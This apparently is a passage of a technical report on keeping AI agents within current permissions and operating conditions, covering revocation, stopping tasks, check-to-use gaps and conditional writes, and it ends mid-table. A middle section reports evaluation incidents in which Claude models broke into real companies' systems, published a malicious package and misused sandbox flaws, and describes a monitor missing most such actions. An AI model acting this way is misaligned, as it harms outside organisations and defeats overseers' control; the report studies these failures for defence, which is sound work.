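
Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of synthetic histories that had the same current permissions but required opposite decisions after the same revocation. A model had to answer both correctly to get credit for a pair. With a summary of at most 256 tokens, three open-weight models got none of 16 pairs right and a fourth got two. When a trusted source also supplied the current decision, they each got 15 or 16.

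GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly from the full history and none from the summary. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so its failure with them doesn't measure its reasoning.

Two of the open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, also had to maintain their own records as events arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly with its own records and 94 with an exact ledger, while Gemma answered 61 and 88. The exact ledger would have fitted within the space allowed for the models' records, so a lack of space did not cause the gap. The prompts may explain some of it, because they described the ledger as complete but warned that the models' own records might be incomplete.

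Gemma also often answered incorrectly when its records were good. In the tests with expiring permissions, its records contained enough to pass a set of fixed checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. The episodes were synthetic and covered few models, so these rates may not carry over to real companies. Still, they are a good reason to keep the record of grants outside the model and let the enforcement point consult it directly.

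The company also has to decide what happens to grants further down the chain. Under *cascading revocation*, withdrawing the manager's permission deletes every grant that depended on it. If the company later rehires her and restores her permission, she has to authorize the agent again. Under the alternative that Choi and colleagues call *persistent-edge*, those grants stay on record but have no effect while she lacks permission. Restoring her permission then also restores the agent's, perhaps without anyone having thought about the agent.

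Cascading revocation can also remove too much access. If it removed everything below the manager without checking for other grants, it would stop the second company's agent too. VERA, a design that Zhou and Zhang describe, avoids this by keeping an agent's access as long as at least one independent path of permission remains.

Agents that copy or replace themselves make the chain of permissions harder to follow. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 100 units that creates two successors. If each inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200 units while each stays within its own limit. A successor that was offline when a permission was revoked may also come back with a saved permission that depends on the revoked one.

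The proposed solution is a ledger outside the agents that divides the unspent budget among an agent's successors and checks the whole line of descent before each action. Restoring an old version of an agent creates a new entry in the ledger and doesn't return what the old version spent. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its budget could get it back by reinstalling an earlier version.

### When a revoked task has stopped

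Suppose the buyer cancels the purchase at 11:00. The agent confirms the cancellation, its process ends, and the issuer revokes its token. But the request for the filters was already waiting in a queue, and at 11:05 the program that empties the queue places the order without checking the token again.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why none of these three signals shows that the task has stopped.

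| Signal | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or service confirms the cancellation | It received the request or tried to stop | Work in progress, subtasks and messages already sent |
| The process ends | That one process is no longer running | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and queued requests |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Work already accepted, and other credentials obtained with the token |

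Their stricter standard applies to one source of permission at a time. The task has stopped under that permission when no new action can depend on it and the company can account for every relevant action that has depended on it. Confirming this takes four steps.

1. The issuer retires the current version of the permission, so nobody can obtain or pass on new permission under it.
2. Every system that could carry out an action sets up a *fence*, after which it refuses anything that relies on the retired version.
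3. Each system reports which actions it accepted before its fence was in place.
4. The company matches every message sent between systems with a record that the recipient accepted it, that a fence stopped it or that it expired.

The fourth step is necessary because two systems can both truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

Work may continue if another permission also covers it, but only after a new decision. For example, if the company has separately authorized the agent to restock filters, the waiting order could go ahead under that permission. The system must first check that the permission covers this exact order and record the change. If it switched the order to the other permission without checking, work the buyer had cancelled could continue under a permission that never covered it.

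The three possible verdicts are that the task has stopped, that it is known to be still active, and that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Wang never count a timeout as proof that a task has stopped.

The tests of this method covered 17 cases on a local program. In both cases where the program only confirmed a cancellation, an already scheduled action still went through. The action also went through when the issuer had retired the permission but no fence was in place. With a fence, the program refused the same kind of action in all four cases, including one after a restart and one in which a process held an outdated copy of the records. The tests involved no outside service, so they show only that the mechanism works where the operator controls every part.

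The buyer's company does not control the supplier's system. If the supplier can neither list waiting orders nor refuse those placed under an old permission, the correct verdict on the cancelled purchase is "undetermined", even if the company's own agent has repeatedly confirmed the cancellation. A verdict that the task has stopped doesn't undo what has already happened. If the supplier accepted the order before it began refusing those placed under the old permission, the filters are still on their way, and the buyer will have to cancel the order with the supplier or send them back.

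## Verifying the conditions the system runs under

*Operating conditions are* the assumptions under which somebody tested or approved a system. If one of them is false, good test results are a poor guide to what the system will do next. For example, a purchasing agent can be the right agent and have the buyer's current permission, but still do harm if its operator thinks it is placing orders in a test copy of the ordering system when the orders are real.

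| Condition | Assumption about the purchasing agent | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | It can reach the supplier and nothing else | Connection attempts from its machine |
| Test or live environment | Its orders are real | The supplier's record of which system holds the account |
| Permitted targets | It contacts only approved suppliers | The company's list, compared with the network log |
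| Data quality | The price list is complete and in dollars | A recent invoice |
| Sensor health | The warehouse scale that counts filters is accurate | A known weight |
| Time and place | Its clock is right and its server is in an approved country | A time server and the hosting company's records |

An approval should state each condition as a limit that somebody can measure. Engineers of self-driving cars call the full set of limits an *operational design domain*, a term from SAE International's standard J3016. It might restrict a car to motorways, speeds below 100 km/h and visibility above 200 metres. If *x*ᵢ is the measured value of condition *i* and *L*ᵢ is its approved range, the system is within its limits only if

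*x*ᵢ ∈ *L*ᵢ for every *i*.

If any value is outside its range, the verdict is a mismatch. If no value is outside its range but a measurement is missing, the verdict is undetermined. The limits also have to cover combinations of conditions, because a car that passed its tests in heavy rain by day and in dry weather at night may still be unsafe in heavy rain at night.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

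After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

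The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments. Neither company knew about the access until the review. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models, because the tests were meant to measure the full abilities of the models being tested.

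Press accounts differ on whether the models escaped their test environment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that they "broke out" of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, by Anthropic's account, they did not escape. The correction fits the facts better, because the models had no barrier to defeat, although everyone assumed there was one.

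The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered the systems of a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it was simulated and continued |
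| Internal research model | 1 | Lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and entered one company's application | Treated the systems as part of the exercise for most of the run, then recognised a real company and stopped |

The shared name was an accident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers usually check whether an invented company name is already in use, but they missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model would find the fictional company but, according to Anthropic, set no limits on where else it could look. When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its target, it found the real company and took the matching name as a sign that it was in the right place. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

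Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and unacceptable. It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities and partly because the system date was in 2026. Those organisations were genuine and the date was correct.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It was somewhat optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. Its longer assessment in September was much less reassuring. Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements. It also reported a fourth incident that the July review had missed, which occurred in January and involved an early version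 of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

The research model's decision to stop was also unusual. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued for much longer.

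### Whether a model's suspicion can serve as a check

All three models encountered signs that they were on the real internet. The September assessment is the best evidence against relying on even a careful model to check its own surroundings using such signs. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the incident, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions.

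So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but seldom did once it had a plan that depended on the internet being simulated. It assumed the internet was simulated when interpreting each new observation that should have tested that assumption, so its interpretations repeated the error.

Suspicion also had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replies that mentioned the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. An explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the replays.

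Reminders quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the latest message was a reminder to stay within the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it had permission to act. In follow-up questions, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed its behaviour, since it already believed the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Checking only whether the company was real would therefore not have corrected the mistake about permission.

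A model can also lead another model to conclude wrongly that no harm is occurring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A monitor that checks operating conditions should therefore get its facts from the network rather than from the model's description of it.

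Newer models behave better, but it isn't clear why. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Siren, a later set of tests in which Anthropic deliberately left flaws in 26 isolated environments. Mythos 5 misused what it found outside in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for four recent models. The four also raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers can't tell whether suspicion or training made them cautious. If it was suspicion, they might be less careful in real work.

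In other tests, models with the same suspicion acted harmfully. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This makes the rates hard to interpret, but shows the danger of letting a model act more freely whenever it believes its environment is simulated.

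A model's doubts are still useful if they can only make it more cautious. A doubt can pause the run until somebody checks the facts, but the model's confidence that it is in a simulation should never count as a match. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task and promised no penalty, the model used it within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 also tried to stop, but a fault in the test software kept its command from working. It tried seven more times during the run and also attacked outside systems. A working stop command is therefore another condition to test before a run starts.

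Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and the study relied heavily on language models to classify the results. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate the incidents. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

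### Testing the assumption from outside

The false assumption was that the machines could not reach the internet, and the most direct test is to try connecting. A tester sets up a server on the internet and tries to send it a random number from inside the evaluation environment. If the server receives the number, the claim of no internet access is false. If nothing arrives, the tester should send another number from an ordinary connected machine to check that the server works. If that number arrives, the first result shows only that the route the tester tried was closed.

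The tester also has to try to get online from every place the model could reach. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model's own machine had direct internet access, so a single attempt from there would probably have exposed the fault. The same attempt could easily have missed the faults in the other two cases, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model sent its traffic through the target machines.

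Somebody who did not configure the environment should do this test. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of how the environment worked, and an engineer who shares the mistaken idea may see what they expect in the settings and never attempt the connection that would show what the network actually allows.

Reading transcripts is a much slower way to find the same fault. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. The connection was open whether or not a model misused it, so testing the connection can reveal the fault without a harmful run.

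The second check is a list of permitted targets, which a firewall or similar control outside the model applies to every connection. The list should use network addresses rather than company names, because the fictional company and the real one had the same name. With this list, Opus 4.7 could still have made the same mistake about the company, but the firewall would have refused the connection.

A list is also useful when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. A connection test would have found no mismatch, because the institute expected the connection to be open. The institute has since stopped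 enabling internet access by default.

Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it can underestimate what a model could do for them. A list of permitted addresses lets testers open only the connections an exercise needs. It may still be too broad if a permitted site lets the model publish as well as read, so the enforcement point may need to limit actions as well as addresses.

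Testers should repeat both checks after every change, including changes outside their control. For example, someone may register a domain that matches a fictional company's name the day after testers check it. Irregular now plans to review its scenarios for such overlaps before each run.

Conditions can also change during a run. The research model began looking elsewhere after its target machine reached a preset 24-hour limit and shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. Both environments might have passed a test at the start, so testers also need to check during the run that the target is still available.

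### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out the rules under which the evaluations resumed. By default, an evaluation must run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

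Before an evaluation, testers should ask the model to search for a way out of the test environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. This may uncover indirect routes that a simple connection test would miss. During the evaluation, a monitor with a copy of the permitted scope should watch the model's actions and network traffic. In its own evaluations, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

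Prompts must now state which targets and actions are within scope and phrase boundaries as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access". The new wording is safer because an instruction still applies when the environment is misconfigured. The old wording was a claim about the environment, and once it became false, it encouraged the models to treat anything they could reach as part of a simulation.

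Later results from Siren suggest that clear instructions help but can't replace the firewall. Adding six rules and a description of the isolated environment to the prompt reduced the number of times models left that environment by 68% to 96%, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers of aircraft and robots have long dealt with conditions that change while a system is running, usually by using *run-time assurance*. An independent monitor compares current conditions with approved limits and switches to a simpler fallback before the system crosses them. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system while conditions allow, and a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly takes over when they don't.

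The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose a warehouse robot approaches a closed area at speed *v*, the monitor checks its position every *T* seconds and the fallback brakes at a constant rate *a*. The robot may travel a distance *vT* before the next check, and then needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the remaining distance is no more than

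*d* = *vT* + *v*²/2*a*.

At 2 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, *d* is 3 metres. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, *d* rises to 5 metres. A monitor that still used 3 metres would react too late, so somebody has to check the operating condition that the monitor's limit depends on.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use a similar arrangement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, regardless of what the pilot was trying to do or why it went wrong.

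For the purchasing agent, the fallback could be to prepare orders for the buyer to submit. The monitor would switch the agent to this mode if, for example, it contacted an address not on the list. The switch would have to happen before the agent sent an order, because the monitor cannot stop an order once the supplier accepts it. Anthropic's new classifier can likewise block an action before it happens.

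### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large in certain kinds of manual flight. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time without checking it against the other, so it could act on a faulty reading.

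On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

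On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's preliminary investigation report (2019) recorded 74.5 degrees from the left sensor and about 15 from the right. Ethiopian and US investigators later disagreed about what had damaged the left sensor, but both concluded that MCAS had acted on its false readings.

A simple comparison would have detected both faults. If α₁ and α₂ are the two readings and δ is the largest acceptable difference, MCAS should not act when

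|α₁ − α₂| > δ.

The differences were about 21 and 59 degrees. Boeing had designed a warning for pilots that appeared when the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have. The warning only informed the pilots, so it would not have stopped MCAS.

In a 2019 safety recommendation report, the US National Transportation Safety Board also identified a problem with how Boeing tested its assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. The simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings that such a fault would set off. Their reactions were weak evidence of how a crew would cope in a real failure.

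Before US regulators let the aircraft carry passengers again, Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors. If they differ too much, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. It can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. An essential function would need at least three sensors, so that the computer could discard a reading that disagreed with the other two. More sensors help only if they don't share a fault, a problem covered in "When the source is wrong, unreachable or not independent".

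## When facts change between the check and the action

A correct check can still lead to a wrong action if the fact changes before the action takes effect. For example, the purchasing agent might look up the buyer's approval, spend a few seconds composing the order and send it after the buyer has withdrawn approval.

| Time | Event | Buyer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent looks up the approval and finds it in force | In force |
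| 10:00:03 | The model starts writing the order | In force |
| 10:00:06 | The buyer withdraws the approval | Withdrawn |
| 10:00:10 | The supplier accepts the order and enters it as 7731 | Withdrawn |
| 10:00:11 | A checker finds order 7731 in the ledger | Withdrawn |

The lookup at 10:00:00 and the ledger check at 10:00:11 were both correct, but the company still bought forty filters without permission because the buyer changed their mind in the ten seconds between the lookup and the order. Security engineers call this interval the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, or TOCTOU. A source that is already old when the agent reads it is a separate problem (see "When the source is out of date").

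The idea comes from operating systems. A Unix program with special privileges might check that a user is allowed to write to a file, then open the file by name a moment later. In between, an attacker can replace the file with a link to one the user isn't allowed to write to, and the program will open that file instead. The gap between check and action is usually much longer for an AI agent than for an ordinary program, because the model takes several seconds to work out its next step.

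If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the probability of at least one during a gap of length *w* is 1 − e^(−λ*w*), which is close to λ*w* when the gap is short. Suppose a supplier changes a price once an hour on average. With a gap of 10 seconds, about 28 of every 10,000 orders would go out after a price change that the agent had not seen. With a gap of a tenth of a second, the average would be about 0.3 in 10,000. Shortening the gap therefore helps a lot against chance changes, but less against an attacker who can see when the check happens and make the change straight afterwards.

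### How often agents leave a gap

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong made the first attempt to measure the problem in agents that use tools. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office jobs, and looked for cases where one step read something and a later step assumed it had not changed. They labelled the tasks by hand and counted 56 as vulnerable, whether or not anyone had exploited the gap.

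They then tried three defences on an agent running on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector for risky pairs of tools found 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It worked only from descriptions of the tools, but the same two tools can be safe in one task and risky in another.

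Merging two tool calls into one was more useful. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. The merged call still leaves a 0.07-second gap unless the service itself performs both steps as one, although Lilienthal and Hong describe the call as indivisible.

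GPT-4o is now an old model, and the topic has had little attention. Rashidi's 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution and places only two in this category. Later experiments show much more clearly what goes wrong.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. In one test, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 by the time it clicked. On other pages, an advertisement moved to the spot where the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired.

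All ten agents failed both when values changed and when steps expired. Three of them avoided the misplaced clicks because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. This method works when a button moves, but it doesn't detect a rise in the ticket price, because the button to buy the ticket stays the same.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one agent. It records changes to the page while the model is planning and cancels the action if it finds any. Without the monitor, the agent took a wrong action in all 14 test cases, even with a warning in the prompt. With the monitor, it took no wrong actions in ten attempts at each case. The agent didn't necessarily finish the tasks, because the monitor stops the action and alerts the user. On real sites, the monitor may also stop the action for a harmless change, such as a refreshed advertisement.

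The monitor reduced the gap between the last check and the click from roughly 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds, but did not close it. It also checks only the supplier's page. If the buyer withdraws approval in the company's own system, that page doesn't change and the order goes through.

### Whether agents look again

An agent could narrow the gap by rereading the important facts just before it acts. The timing of that last reading can matter more than the agent's overall speed. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent had to click a moving balloon. The researchers kept the response time fixed and changed only which observation determined the click position. At the higher balloon speeds, clicks based on the first observation always missed, and clicks based on the latest one always hit.

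Agents don't reliably take that second look. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, asked Claude Opus 5 to book clinic appointments on a simulated website, which moved the session to another location after the model had read the details. The model could have reopened the original page at any time. What it did depended on the confirmation page:

- When the page showed nothing extra, it succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks.
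- When the page reminded it to check and linked to the record, it succeeded in 2 of 16.
- When the page displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

In a second simulation, the model had to approve insurance claims under a reimbursement limit that changed partway through. Opus 5 looked up the limit again without prompting and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right on its own and nine of ten when the page showed the current policy, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study. The same model can evidently recheck carefully in one task and not at all in another, so it makes sense for the software to display the current value at the last step. The value can still change after the page displays it.

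### Conditional writes

To close the gap completely, the check and the effect must happen in one indivisible, or *atomic*, step. Usually only the system that stores the record can do this, because only it can block other changes while it compares and writes.

The most common method is a *conditional write*. The system gives each record a version number and raises it by one at every change. A program that wants to change the record sends the version it read along with the new contents. If *v* is that number and *V* is the record's current version, the system writes the change only if

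*v* = *V*,

and it makes the comparison and the change without letting any other write in between. Databases often call this compare-and-swap. On the web, a client can make the same request with a header called If-Match.

Suppose the purchasing agent shares a monthly budget with a maintenance agent. The budget record is at version 12 and shows $5,000 left. The purchasing agent wants to spend $4,180 and the maintenance agent wants to spend $3,000. Each reads the record and correctly finds that it can afford its order. With ordinary writes, the purchasing agent saves a balance of $820, then the maintenance agent overwrites it with $2,000. The record now shows $2,000 left, although the agents have committed $7,180.

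With conditional writes, the purchasing agent's change succeeds and raises the version to 13. The system rejects the maintenance agent's change because it carries version 12. The maintenance agent reads the record again, finds $820 and doesn't place its order. This works only if each agent updates the budget before it orders, because a rejection after the order would come too late to stop it.

If the purchasing agent's write succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, a retry with version 12 will fail because the agent's own write has already changed the record. The agent should then look for its order's reference number in the record before concluding that someone else changed it first.

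Conditional writes add little overhead when conflicts are rare but waste work when they are common. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had sixteen programs try to change the same record at once. Each time, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again. Starting again takes much more time and money for an agent that needs ten seconds and a paid model call for each attempt than for an ordinary program.

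Like Shajari's version number for permissions, a single version number for the whole record can cause needless refusals, for example after a colleague corrects a typo in the budget's description. Giving each field its own version number would avoid this, but somebody then has to decide which fields each action depends on.

Browsers have no general equivalent. Jiang and colleagues propose one in which an agent would submit a click with a condition, such as the identity of the button and the price beside it, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. Until browsers support this, an agent that works through web pages can shorten the gap between its check and its action but can't eliminate it, unless the website checks the condition itself.

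### Numbered locks

A *lock* takes the opposite approach and keeps others out of a record while one program works on it. Locks suit agents badly because the model's planning causes much of the delay. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, point out that a lock held only during each tool call lets others change the record while the agent plans, whereas a lock held for the whole job makes unrelated work wait.

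A lock also needs an expiry time, or a program that crashes while holding it would block all the others forever. But the program holding the lock may only be slow. Suppose a stock-updating program takes a one-minute lock on the warehouse record, then its machine freezes for two minutes. The lock expires, and a second program takes it and saves a new count. When the first program resumes, it still has its old result ready to save and no sign that its lock has expired. Checking the clock before saving wouldn't fully solve this, because the program could freeze again between the check and the save.

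Numbering the locks lets the warehouse record itself refuse the late write. Each new lock gets a higher number, often called a *fencing token*, and the holder attaches it to every write. The record keeps the highest number *m* it has accepted and refuses any write whose number *n* is lower:

accept only if *n* ≥ *m*.

If the frozen program held lock 51 and its replacement wrote with lock 52, the record will reject the old result whenever it arrives. The lock numbers have to be compared in the same indivisible step as the write. But if the frozen program resumes before its replacement has written anything, the record doesn't yet contain 52 and will accept 51. The replacement should therefore also use a conditional write, so that it can't overwrite a change it hasn't read.

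The permission version numbers in "Verifying that permission still holds" apply the same idea to approvals.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a large outage because one of its programs relied on a check that had gone out of date. No AI agent was involved, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events unusually clearly. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Customers' programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of working machines.

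AWS updated these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produced plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so updates could continue if one copy failed. Before starting a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of DNS names, which normally didn't take long.

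Late on 19 October 2025, the following happened.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every name and started a clean-up of much older plans.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the new plan with its old one.
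5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the name.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that needed a new connection to DynamoDB in the region could no longer find it. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. Problems in services that depended on DynamoDB lasted much longer, and the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

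The Enactors already wrote each update in a transaction, so two of them could not leave a name with parts of both plans. But an Enactor checked whether its plan was newer only once, before its first transaction, and relied on that result for every name it updated. Because the check was made outside the transactions, they could not protect against its result going out of date.

A numbered write would have stopped the fourth step. Suppose the delayed Enactor held plan 110 and the other had already applied plan 145. If each name had stored the number of its current plan and rejected any plan with a lower number, plan 110 could not have replaced plan 145. The clean-up needed a similar safeguard, because it deleted old plans without checking whether they were in use.

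AWS switched off both programs worldwide. It said it would fix the fault before turning them back on and add protections against incorrect plans, but it did not describe the new mechanism.

### What must be current when the action takes effect

A conditional write protects only the record whose version it compares. The supplier's price list doesn't change when the buyer withdraws approval, so an order that depends only on the price list's version will still go through. To cover the other facts as well, Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires five things to be current when an action takes effect.

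| Requirement | Order 7731 | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | The buyer's approval is in force | The buyer withdraws it |
| Current premises | The filters still cost $104.50 each | The price rises |
| Completed dependencies | A stock count that the buyer asked for has finished | The count is still running |
| Exact effect | The order is for the items and address the buyer approved | The agent changes the address |
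| An eligible path | The purchasing task is still open | The company has given the task to another agent |

All five must belong to the same approval. Suppose the buyer approves forty filters at $104.50. The price rises to $118, and the buyer approves the order again at that price but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force. A careless checker could match the first approval when testing whether any approval is in force, and the second when testing whether any approval names the current price. The order would pass both tests even though nobody now approves the purchase at $118. If a manager has separately approved the order at $118, however, it should go through even though the buyer's approvals no longer cover it.

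The facts usually belong to different systems, so no single database can check them all in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The system that performs the action checks the reservation and marks it as used in the same step as the action.

He compared this with simpler methods in a test where an agent updated a support ticket and a separate service held the approval. The ticket itself did not change. Each result was the same in all 15 runs.

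| Method | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Update goes through | Update goes through |
| Conditional write on the ticket's version | Update goes through | Update goes through |
| Rereading both services before the write | Refused | Update goes through |
| Reservation used up by the write | Refused | Refused |

In the last case, the approval service refused to issue the reservation because the withdrawal came first. A withdrawal that comes after the reservation has no effect on it. If τ is the reservation's lifetime and each clock is within ε of the true time, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε after the service issued the reservation. With a lifetime of ten seconds and clocks accurate to half a second, that is at most eleven seconds. By choosing the lifetime, the company therefore limits a gap whose length would otherwise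 be unknown.

A reservation with a very short lifetime can expire before it reaches the system that would use it. In one setup, reservations typically took 342 milliseconds to get there, so almost none with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds arrived in time. After a change to how the client ran its requests, about 95% did.

### Failures in real products

To see whether real products have such faults, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. All the reported faults had been fixed. In five, an approval remained usable after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw let a user approve a script by name, then ran it after someone had rewritten it. In another, an action waiting in a queue still ran after the operator had tightened the policy.

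In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action. The product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval window had not displayed. Closing the gap between approval and action would not have fixed these faults. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows that both kinds of fault occur, but not how common either is across the industry.

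### What models do when permission changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models respect a change in authorization during a task. Each of five models was told in its prompt to make an update only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test program withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. In some runs the models got no signal of this, in others they got a notice, and in others they had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often they finished the task with an unauthorized action.

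| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
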